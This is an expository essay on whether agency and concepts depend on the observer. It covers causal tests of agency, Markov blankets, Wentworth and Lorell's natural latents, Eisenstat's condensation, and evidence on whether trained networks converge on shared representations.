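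This difference doesn't matter for predicting what a system will do in situations that the table covers, so a behavioural account is enough for that purpose. It does matter for changing the system's goal, or for predicting what the system will do after damage or in a situation that nobody recorded. The table's size also weakens it as an objection to behavioural accounts. Nobody could build a table for a system that deals flexibly with long and varied histories, so a real machine of ordinary size that behaves this way must work out at least some of its responses from a more compact set of internal states.

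## Who decides where the agent ends and which variables count?

The robot with the counter and the robot with the table were easy to compare because someone had already decided what was part of each robot, what it sensed and what it did. Choices like these make up a frame, and every test of agency needs one. Two observers who choose different frames may disagree about whether the same system is an agent.

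### How leaving out a variable changes the labels

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels their procedure assigns are relative to the variables in the model. Their example has three variables. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. Three modellers study this system, but two of them leave out a variable:

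| Variables in the model | Labelled as a decision | Labelled as a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The first modeller finds that the designer draws a different blueprint if the workshop starts to interpret blueprints differently or people start to measure temperature on another scale. The second modeller leaves out the blueprint and finds that a new scale leads to a different thermometer. The thermometer seems to respond to the scale, so the procedure labels it a decision. The third modeller includes the blueprint but nothing after the thermometer. The designer adjusts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer a utility. In general, leaving out a utility makes its causes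 look like utilities, and leaving out a decision makes its effects look like decisions.

Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction between these results, because the thermometer's mechanism variable means different things in different models. If a model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the workshop's rule for turning blueprints into thermometers; if not, it is just the probability of each kind of thermometer.

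The same thing happens with the mouse on the ice. If the modeller leaves out the mouse's choice, the mechanism for its position is the overall probability that it ends up on the right. That probability falls from 75% to 25% when the cheese moves to the left, so the position looks like a decision. If the modeller leaves out the cheese instead, the mouse still changes its choice when someone reverses the ice, so the position looks like a utility. A model that contains only the position has no agent in it.

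The level of detail in a model can also change the number of agents. A detailed model of the actor-critic system has two agents, an actor whose objective is to have the critic rate its actions highly and a critic whose objective is to predict their rewards accurately. A model with only the action, the resulting state and the reward has a single agent whose objective is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. The simpler one makes it easier to see that the system has an incentive to control the state, because the existing method for finding such incentives applies only to models with one agent.

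They also give some advice on choosing variables. Someone must be able to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. A variable's values must cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically rule out a value of another. These rules exclude some bad choices, but all three thermometer models could satisfy them.

### Systems that draw their own boundaries

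Some researchers think that a real agent shouldn't need an observer to mark it off from its surroundings. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for agency:

1. **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its environment.
2. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interactions with the environment.
3. **Normativity:** the system regulates these interactions according to norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

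They apply the conditions to five cases:

| System | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

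They argue that rejecting the first condition leads to an infinite regress. If an agent needs an observer to define its boundary, and the observer is also an agent, then a second observer must define the first one's boundary, and so on. This argument seems too quick, because an agent might need an observer to define its boundary but not to exist. A mountain, for example, exists without a geographer, even if a geographer has to decide where it ends.

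Barandiaran and colleagues define the system by how its processes depend on one another. In a cell, each chemical process depends on at least one other process in the network, helps sustain at least one other, and would run down in isolation. These processes make up the system. Sunlight may sustain the network but doesn't depend on it, so it belongs to the environment. The system's norms come from what the network needs to keep going. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that networks of habits or patterns of brain activity could also form such systems. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from the simplest cells to human autonomy.

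This account excludes machines that only optimise a function chosen by their designers. A chess computer would therefore not be an agent, although its opponent still has good reason to ask what it is trying to do.

The second condition also makes the definition depend on an observer again. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that an agent must supply the energy for its actions, because the wind supplies most of the energy when a bird glides. Correlations aren't enough either, since someone who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as someone who falls. They propose instead that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment, as the diver does by jumping. But they concede that whether something is a change in these conditions or just part of the interaction "is often a matter of choice for the modeler". Carey raises much the same problem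 by objecting that physical systems aren't already divided into mechanisms and other variables.

### Four choices that come first

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, split these conditions into four and argue that nobody can check any of them without first making a choice:

- **Boundary.** A person's stick could count as part of the person or part of the environment. For a learning program, the agent could be the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The optimal policy can depend on which boundary one draws.
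- **Source of action.** A bird is the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall is not the source of its own collapse when a wrecking ball hits it. A causal test of this difference depends on the chosen variables, as the thermometer shows.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, one needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
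- **Adaptivity.** A fixed rule may give different outputs for different inputs. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to future work.

Their conclusion is also stronger than some of the claims that support it. They claim only that, in some cases, two plausible sets of variables lead to opposite verdicts on the source of action, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. Both claims allow for systems that get the same verdict in every plausible frame. Every verdict might still require some frame, but this would matter much less if changing the frame didn't change the verdict.

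### Looking for the boundary in the data

Perhaps an observer could avoid choosing a boundary by finding one in the system's statistics. The usual tool is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the variables inside it independent of those outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

In a causal graph, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the variables outside it tells them nothing more about the variable inside. Pearl introduced the idea to work out which variables matter for an inference. Karl Friston later used it to describe the boundary between a living thing and its environment, as part of the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how self-organising systems persist.

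*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) examines an influential simulation that Friston published in 2013. In the simulation, particles move through a fluid and affect nearby particles. Friston recorded which particles influenced which, chose the eight most densely connected as the inside, and traced their Markov blanket. The particles in the blanket surrounded these eight, much like a cell membrane.

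This result depends partly on Friston's choices. Bruineberg and colleagues find it unsurprising that the blanket formed a ring, because the forces act only over short distances. Friston also counted electrochemical influences but not mechanical ones, and a different threshold for counting an influence would have changed the connections. More broadly, they object that many researchers have treated a Markov blanket as part of the world, when it is part of a model, like a contour line on a map.

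They use the knee-jerk reflex to show how a blanket can differ from a physical boundary. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can also make these neurons fire. If we treat the command as the inside, its blanket includes both the neurons and the hammer. The hammer is included because if the neurons fired and no hammer struck the knee, the brain probably sent a command. The hammer would then be part of the patient's boundary. Treating the neurons as the inside doesn't help, because the blanket would then include someone else kicking the patient's leg, which also moves it.

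A more detailed model would put the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, which would remove the hammer from the blanket. One could keep adding steps closer to the brain, and each would move the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that where a blanket lies depends at least partly on the model, so mathematics alone can't show where an organism ends.

Newer algorithms give the observer fewer choices to make. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, assume that the world follows equations of this form:

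- change in the outside = f(outside, boundary) + noise
- change in the boundary = g(outside, boundary, inside) + noise
- change in the inside = h(boundary, inside) + noise

The inside and the outside can influence each other only through the boundary. The algorithm labels each observed element as inside, outside or boundary, in a way that explains the data with simple dynamics. These labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow things that exchange matter with their environment, such as flames. In tests, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass on an impact.

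Beck and Ramstead also correct a technical problem with earlier methods, which were used to find blankets in the long-run distribution of a system's states. Systems that follow the equations above generally have no blanket in that distribution, so Beck and Ramstead instead look for independence between whole histories.

Someone still has to decide what to record, and the equations assume that a boundary exists. A larger problem is that the algorithm finds objects, not agents. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the idea to product design, treats the surface of a cup as its Markov blanket and points out that the algorithm gives no guidance about what a blanket should mean or do. Beck and Ramstead themselves write that a blanket only indicates a possible division into two interacting subsystems. Their equations don't show which side is the agent, since swapping the inside and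 the outside gives equations of the same form. Beck and Ramstead also classify objects by how their boundaries behave, whatever is inside, so the robot with the counter and the robot with the table would be in the same class.

Flint's notion of an optimising system avoids drawing a boundary between agent and environment by including both. The 2020 definition, quoted by Kenton and colleagues, covers any region of the world that reliably ends up in one of a few target states. Mr Jones and his garden form such a system because the grass usually ends up green, and nobody has to decide whether the sprinkler is part of Mr Jones. But a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also seems to fit the definition, and an observer must still choose which part of the universe to consider and what counts as a small set of targets.

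To predict what Mr Jones would do in another garden, we would also have to separate him from this one. Flint adds redirectability, which roughly means that changing part of the system can give it a different target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that redirectability would identify decisions, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. For example, replanting the lawn could change its final colour, just as changing Mr Jones's mind could.

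### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that heads for some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Adding a detail to any description of a goal gives a different goal that the same behaviour might fit.

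Experiments can separate many of these goals. If someone swaps the cheese for bread, a hungry mouse will probably eat the bread, while a mouse that wants only cheese won't. No finite series of experiments could separate every possible goal, but that doesn't by itself make goals subjective, just as height is objective even though no ruler can measure it with unlimited precision.

Their second example has two mice that choose at the same time, each taking the other's choice into account. The causal graph then contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities no longer works. Game theory can handle this, but it requires assumptions about what the mice know and whether they are competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Goals can therefore be hard to measure, but this does not show that they depend on the observer. Kenton and colleagues avoid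 loops among the choices by allowing loops only among mechanisms, such as the mice's policies.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that one can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to tell from their weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They argue that a goal has no unique signature in a network's weights because many different sets of weights can achieve it. But the two groups of networks had learned different tasks, so an observer could presumably have distinguished them by running them. The experiment is therefore evidence only against identifying goals from weights.

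Their more general argument starts from Dennett's intentional stance. Several descriptions of a system's goals may each predict its behaviour well in different contexts. A measurement therefore shows how well a modelling framework fits the system, but doesn't reveal a goal that exists independently of the framework. This seems right for measures based on prediction, but how well a framework fits still depends on the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful. They mainly want researchers to state their assumptions, use the measures only in suitable settings, and study goal-directed behaviour in multi-agent simulations.

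### Relative but not arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a frame. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h, her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are equally correct, and once someone has specified the frame, a measurement settles which one applies. Adding the train's velocity converts the first figure into the second.

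The labels in the thermometer example are like velocities in some ways. Experiments determine them once someone has chosen the variables, and the first modeller can work out what the other two will find. But the second modeller can't work out what the first will find, because the second's smaller model contains no information about blueprints. Some frames for agency therefore contain more information than others, which isn't true of frames for velocity.

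This gives us a reason to prefer some frames. The third modeller thinks the designer wants a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake, and so would expect the same blueprint if people adopted a new temperature scale. The first modeller would correctly expect a different one. Similarly, someone who thinks the mouse just wants to be on the right will be surprised when it follows the cheese to the left. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest one could choose frames for their predictive or explanatory power. A choice made on that basis wouldn't be arbitrary, although it would depend on which interventions the observer cared about. For example, if nobody will ever change the temperature scale, the third modeller has lost nothing by leaving out correctness.

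These replies work best against the claim about the source of action. Experiments settle the labels for a given set of variables, and further experiments can show that one set predicts better than another. But an observer still has to think of the variables, and researchers studying natural latents are investigating whether different observers would arrive at the same ones.

Predictions can rule out some boundaries between an agent and its environment, but they can't always decide between them. Someone who thought that the water company's timer was part of Mr Jones would wrongly expect the sprinkler to stop when he moved away. But in Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we can make the same predictions whether we count the stick as part of the person or part of the environment, and the choice is then as harmless as measuring motion relative to the train or the ground. If someone shortens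 the stick, one observer will say that the agent has changed and the other that its environment has, but they may agree about everything that happens next.

Interventions can show that the robot mouse is following the lamp and not the cheese. But they can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test, or determine how much a goal must improve predictions before it counts as meaningful.

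The claim about adaptivity is the hardest to answer. Two observers may disagree about whether the robot that switches sides after each failure adapts, because one looks at how often it goes to the right and the other looks at its fixed rule. No experiment could show who is correct, because they would predict the same result for every experiment.

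## Are there concepts that every observer of the same world would share?

If an observer's choice of variables affects what counts as an agent, it matters whether other observers would choose the same ones. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed that they often would, because the world itself makes some concepts more natural than others. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, quotes a summary that defines abstractions as "relatively low-dimensional summaries which capture information relevant for prediction". The temperature of a gas, for example, replaces the positions and speeds of countless molecules with one number, which is enough to predict what a thermometer will show.

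The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Compact summaries of the world exist. For most physical systems, a few numbers contain nearly all the information that matters far away.
- Many kinds of mind find the same summaries.
- People use these summaries in everyday thought, as when they talk about trees and cars.

Each claim could be true without the next. The world might allow many equally good summaries, so that different minds settled on different ones. Minds might also converge on summaries that people happen to lack, as some ancient cultures lacked the number zero. The most important question for the study of agency is whether many kinds of mind find the same summaries. The verdict on Mr Jones depends on the variables, but this would matter little if every capable observer of his garden ended up with variables for the rain, the sprinkler and the grass.

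The field is small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that it occupies the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

### Information that survives at a distance

In early work, Wentworth asked which facts about a thing still make a difference far away from it. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) compares the world to the party game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player passes it on correctly 90% of the time. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original message, while the tenth is right only 55% of the time and has less than 0.01 bits.

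Information about the original can never increase along the line and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Often it levels off at nothing. If some of it survives, then far enough along the line the players must be passing on the surviving part almost perfectly. Wentworth proves that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, which means that some function of one message always equals some function of the next:

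f(message n) = g(message n + 1), with probability 1

For example, if players muddle the words but never change the number of syllables, that number will survive however long the line is.

In a box of gas, successive moments take the place of the players. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules, so a record of their present positions soon becomes useless for prediction. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from one moment to the next. Physicists describe gases with these quantities, or with equivalent ones such as temperature, density and pressure.

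The constraint may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and keeps doing this. Every cut adds a random error of about a millimetre, so no single piece reliably preserves the original length. But the average length changes less with each generation, because there are more errors to cancel out. After many generations, the average is still as good a guide to the original length as one direct copy.

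In a comment on the theorem, Leon Lang gave what he called an "uncharitable summary", which was that the probabilities the latest message implies for the original message are enough to predict the original, and that these probabilities eventually converge. He considered the first claim a tautology. The objection is fair, because these probabilities could be as complicated as the messages themselves, so the theorem doesn't show that the information that survives is compact.

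Other critics objected in 2023 that the theorem covers only the limit of infinite distance. They argued that most useful concepts are like the speed of a turning gear, which matters to someone standing next to it but makes no difference in another galaxy. Wentworth had a related theorem about what an observer could still recover after repeatedly forgetting one variable and guessing it from the rest, but it required infinitely many variables. One critic complained that it therefore did not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

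### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, avoid infinite limits by starting from as few as two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations, although nobody observes it directly. They call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, neither observation gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
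2. **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

In a gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks, so it is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because once you know the temperature, the molecules in one give you no further information about those in the other. A complete description of the first chunk would also mediate, but nobody could work it out from the second, so it would not be redundant.

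If two neighbours each write down every evening whether it rained, which is the same for both, and the result of tossing their own coin, then whether it rained is an exact natural latent. Either diary reveals it, and someone who already knows it can learn nothing about one neighbour's coin from the other's diary.

Now suppose that each diary contains only a yes or a no, both equally likely, and that the two diaries agree on 90% of days:

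| | Second diary: yes | Second diary: no |
|---|---|---|
| First diary: yes | 45% | 5% |
| First diary: no | 5% | 45% |

A natural latent would have to be computable from either diary's entry alone. A yes in the first diary sometimes goes with a yes in the second and sometimes with a no, so the latent must have the same value whether the second diary's entry is yes or no. It is therefore the same every day. A constant can't explain why the diaries agree so often, so it fails to mediate between them, and these diaries have no natural latent.

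Observers could explain the second pair of diaries in several ways. One might think the second neighbour copies the first and gets 10% of the entries wrong. Another might think the first copies the second. A third might suppose that both try to record the same hidden event and each gets it right about 94.7% of the time. All three would predict the same diaries, yet none of their latent variables determines any of the others. Wentworth and Lorell associate this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that theories can agree on every prediction and still have very different contents.

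More data can make the third observer's hidden event close to a natural latent. If each neighbour made eleven independent attempts to record it, a majority vote within either diary would be wrong on fewer than one day in 100,000, so either diary alone would almost always be enough to identify the event.

### Why a natural latent can be translated

The central theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant quantity. The proof is short for exact cases with two observations. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant quantity, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The observations are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ leaves no uncertainty about R. In the example of the first two diaries, any latent variable that fully explains how they are related must include whether it rained.

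A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest possible redundant variable, since it determines all the others. If two observers each have a natural latent for the same observations, each can work out the other's, much as one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when one observer, Alice, can be sure that her concept is a function of another observer's concept, without knowing what Bob's concept is. They make three assumptions:

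- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
- They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- Each has a latent variable that fully explains how the two parts are related.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural. If it is natural, Bob's variable determines it, because Bob's variable is a mediator. To prove the converse, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. He could use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

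The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob might use the rain and the first neighbour's coin together as his latent variable. Alice's concept of rain would be part of his, but she couldn't work out the coin's result from the rain alone. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that observers will share the same set of concepts.

Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also measure how far they fall short. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent variable that remains after seeing one observation, and the mediation error measures how much dependence between the observations the latent variable leaves unexplained. With two observations, the theorem becomes

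uncertainty about R given Λ ≤ mediation error of Λ + 2 × redundancy error of R

In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and works out the median, which shows which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, since someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the first batch's median by just 0.058 bits on average. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation reduces this to 0.058.

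The example illustrates the theorem well, but neither variable is strictly a natural latent. The median doesn't mediate, because a first batch with 900 heads suggests that the second will have about 900 too. The bias isn't redundant, because 1,000 flips reveal it only to within a few percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between two batches of rolls. Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to determine from one batch, but leaves more of the correlation between batches unexplained. Temperature has the same problem in principle, although an error of a few bits is negligible compared with the information needed to describe a gas.

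### Who chooses the observations?

The 2025 paper uses finite observations, gives complete proofs and puts limits on the errors. This addresses the complaints about infinity and much of the criticism that Wentworth's earlier arguments were only sketches. The results still depend on how an observer divides up the world.

Critics illustrated this problem in 2023 with two particles. Suppose both are about 10 cm to the left of a mark or both about 10 cm to the right, with small independent errors. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is very nearly a natural latent. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the displacement between them. Only the centre of mass reveals the side. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large, these two quantities are independent, so there is no correlation for a latent variable to account for.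 The side is no longer a natural latent, although both descriptions contain the same information.

Wentworth replied that observers have a strong physical reason to divide the world into local patches, since things mostly affect what is near them and the senses receive information from one place at a time. Critics answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it combines distant particles. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division, which is a much weaker assumption than having the same concepts, because they might agree only on two places or two times. But this assumption means the theorem can't settle a dispute between observers who divide the world differently, as the modellers of the thermometer did.

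The theorem also doesn't account for how hard it is to translate a concept. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the output can contain all the information in the input. Similarly, Bob's concept might determine Alice's even though no one could ever compute hers from his. To find their own concepts inside an AI system, people need a translation they can compute.

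The theorem also doesn't show that minds learn natural latents, or that trees and agents are examples of them. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect minds to learn them. A system with limited capacity benefits from storing only the smallest variable that connects its observations, and a system that can't rely on any single input benefits from tracking information available from many. Both reasons seem plausible, but they apply only where a natural latent exists, and the example of the diaries that agree 90% of the time shows how easily one can fail to exist.

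### Concepts as well-organised notebooks

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, starts from the questions an observer might want to answer. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) contrasts it with ordinary compression. A compressed file saves space, but someone usually has to unpack it to look up a single fact. Condensation sorts information into pieces so that a few of them are enough to answer a typical question. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls this property local relevance.

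Demski explains the theory with an information desk. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. For example, suppose that fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 100 pages of their own, as well as the same 50 pages on differential equations:

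| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Two notebooks, each including the equations | 150 | 300 |
| One notebook containing everything | 250 | 250 |
| Three notebooks, with one just for the equations | 150 | 250 |

Giving the equations their own notebook is at least as good as either alternative, whatever the visitor asks. In the mathematical version, the questions are variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy measures the notebooks' length. The entropy of the fetched notebooks is never less than the entropy of the variables the visitor asked about. The condensation is perfect if these entropies are equal for every set of questions.

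Eisenstat proves that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables approximately correspond to each other. *Elementary condensation* (2026) summarizes this as the claim that data have a right set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on them. The correspondence is between groups of latent variables. In the perfect case, each latent variable can be worked out from its counterpart together with the broader variables that help answer all the same questions and more.

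With two observations, a perfect condensation exists exactly when a natural latent does. The diaries that record the rain therefore have a perfect condensation, and the diaries that agree 90% of the time do not. With more observations, the two theories can give different results. Suppose Ann and Beth both record the rain in their town, while Beth and Cora both record whether their manager came in to the office. No single fact appears in all three diaries, so there is no natural latent for the three together. A condensation can still have one variable for the rain, tagged with Ann and Beth, and another for the manager, tagged with Beth and Cora.

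In March 2026, researchers showed how to turn any approximate natural latent into an approximate condensation whose error is at most the combined error of the two conditions. They also showed that one can recover a natural latent from a condensation for any group of observations, provided that almost no further structure is shared by only some of its members. This makes agreement about natural latents a special case of Eisenstat's result.

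Condensation doesn't always succeed either. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on exactly when their positions match, and people leave each switch up or down at random. Any two of the three facts (the two switch positions and whether the light is on) are independent, so no pair has any common information to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks would contain three bits, although two bits are enough to work out all three facts.

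Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of thought, because it counts the effort of fetching information but not the effort of reasoning with it. The rule for fetching notebooks also seems artificial. If visitors asked only one question at a time, a separate notebook for each answer would be enough, and there would be no reason to form shared concepts. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to explain agreement between observers without assuming a universally correct way to represent the world. But observers who start with different questions may arrive at different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's result similarly depends on the division into observations.

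### Do trained networks find the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts converge in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if they hadn't already narrowed down what it might refer to. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

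One test of whether observers share concepts compares a vision network with a language model, using captioned photographs. For each photograph, a researcher finds the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly, then the ten whose captions the language model represents most similarly to the photograph's own caption, and counts how many photographs are in both sets. With 1,001 photographs, the overlap for unrelated networks would average 1%. Other measures compare the pattern of similarities across all the photographs at once.

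Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for spurious reasons. Networks with more dimensions score higher on many global measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match among all pairs of layers tends to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing between photographs and captions many times and checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from global measures. The networks' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours.

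Whether networks also converge globally is still unsettled. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction after correction. They also examined a finding that networks agree much less about neighbours when the test set is larger. At least part of this drop occurs because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together, which makes the test stricter.

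*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks converge on relations between items, both locally and globally, but not on exact distances. Its global evidence comes from comparing each network's shortest tree of links connecting all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the local evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

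Even strong agreement between networks may come from similar designs, or from training on text, photographs and captions that people made or chose, rather than from the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models scored 0.864 on a global measure of similarity before any training and 0.612 afterwards. It concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data, and isn't evidence of a common model of reality. The comparison is a good reason to be careful with raw scores, but the conclusion goes too far. Untrained networks can be similar because they have barely transformed their inputs, and training could replace that similarity with a smaller amount that reflects what they have learned.

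*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the further possibility that some of the apparent agreement is spurious correlation. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test makes it unlikely that the agreement about neighbours is due to chance. But the test can't rule out shared human data as the cause, because shuffling the captions destroys agreement whether it comes from people or from the world.

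Systems that learn without human examples provide a better test. Researchers have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. This supports the idea that different learners can form the same concepts from the same task, although people invented the game. But a 2023 study trained small networks on the same mathematical task and found that they learned different representations, even with the same design and the same data in the same order.

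## Do shared concepts reveal causal structure, and would they pick out agents?

Two observers can share a concept and still disagree about what would happen if someone changed it. Suppose the two neighbours' diaries record only whether it rained, and always agree. The shared entry is a natural latent, since it can be read from either diary and the diaries have nothing else in common. But at least three causal structures could produce these diaries: both neighbours might look out of the window, the second might copy the first, or the first might copy the second.

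An experimenter could tell the stories apart by making one neighbour write "rain" whatever the weather:

| Probability | Both record the weather | Second copies first | First copies second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second diary has "rain", having read "rain" in the first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second diary has "rain", having made the first neighbour write "rain" | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| First diary has "rain", having made the second neighbour write "rain" | 30% | 30% | 100% |

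The natural latent is the same in all three columns because Wentworth and Lorell define it entirely by the probabilities of the observations. Their proofs use diagrams that look like causal graphs, but the arrows show only how a probability distribution splits into factors.

It is also unclear what it would mean to intervene on the latent. Someone could change the shared entry from "dry" to "rain" by making it rain or by altering both diaries, but only the rain would turn Mr Jones's grass green.

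### Summaries that survive interventions

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a test for whether a coarse model and a detailed one describe the same causal system. The test uses two translations. One, τ, turns each detailed state into a coarse state, such as the temperature of a gas. The other, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. For every intervention i that the modeller allows, the following must hold:

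τ(outcomes of i in the detailed model) = outcomes of ω(i) in the coarse model

A coarse model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same probability distribution as summarising the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. Later researchers have added further conditions.

Suppose Mr Jones has two sprinklers and two flower beds. Each litre from the front sprinkler puts 0.6 litres into the first bed and 0.2 into the second, while each litre from the back sprinkler puts in 0.3 and 0.5. A coarse model might use one equation, water in the beds = 0.8 × water used. If he runs 10 litres through the front sprinkler, the beds get 6 + 2 = 8 litres, and if he runs them through the back sprinkler, the beds get 3 + 5 = 8. The coarse model gives 8 litres in both cases, so it passes. But if the back sprinkler sprayed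 half of those 8 litres onto the path, the beds would get either 8 litres or 4 depending on the sprinkler, and no equation based only on the total water used could predict which.

Total cholesterol fails for the same reason. Researchers once thought it was an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by assigning patients to diets that changed it. Raising total cholesterol increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. The total includes two types of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. According to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues reported in 2017, LDL makes heart disease more likely and HDL makes it less likely. Two diets could therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease. The example would work even if HDL had no effect, as long as LDL had one.

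A variable can fail this test and still be easy to measure. As *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) explains, doctors usually measure total cholesterol and HDL and use them to estimate LDL. The paper treats the total as a constraint that links the components, not as another cause alongside them.

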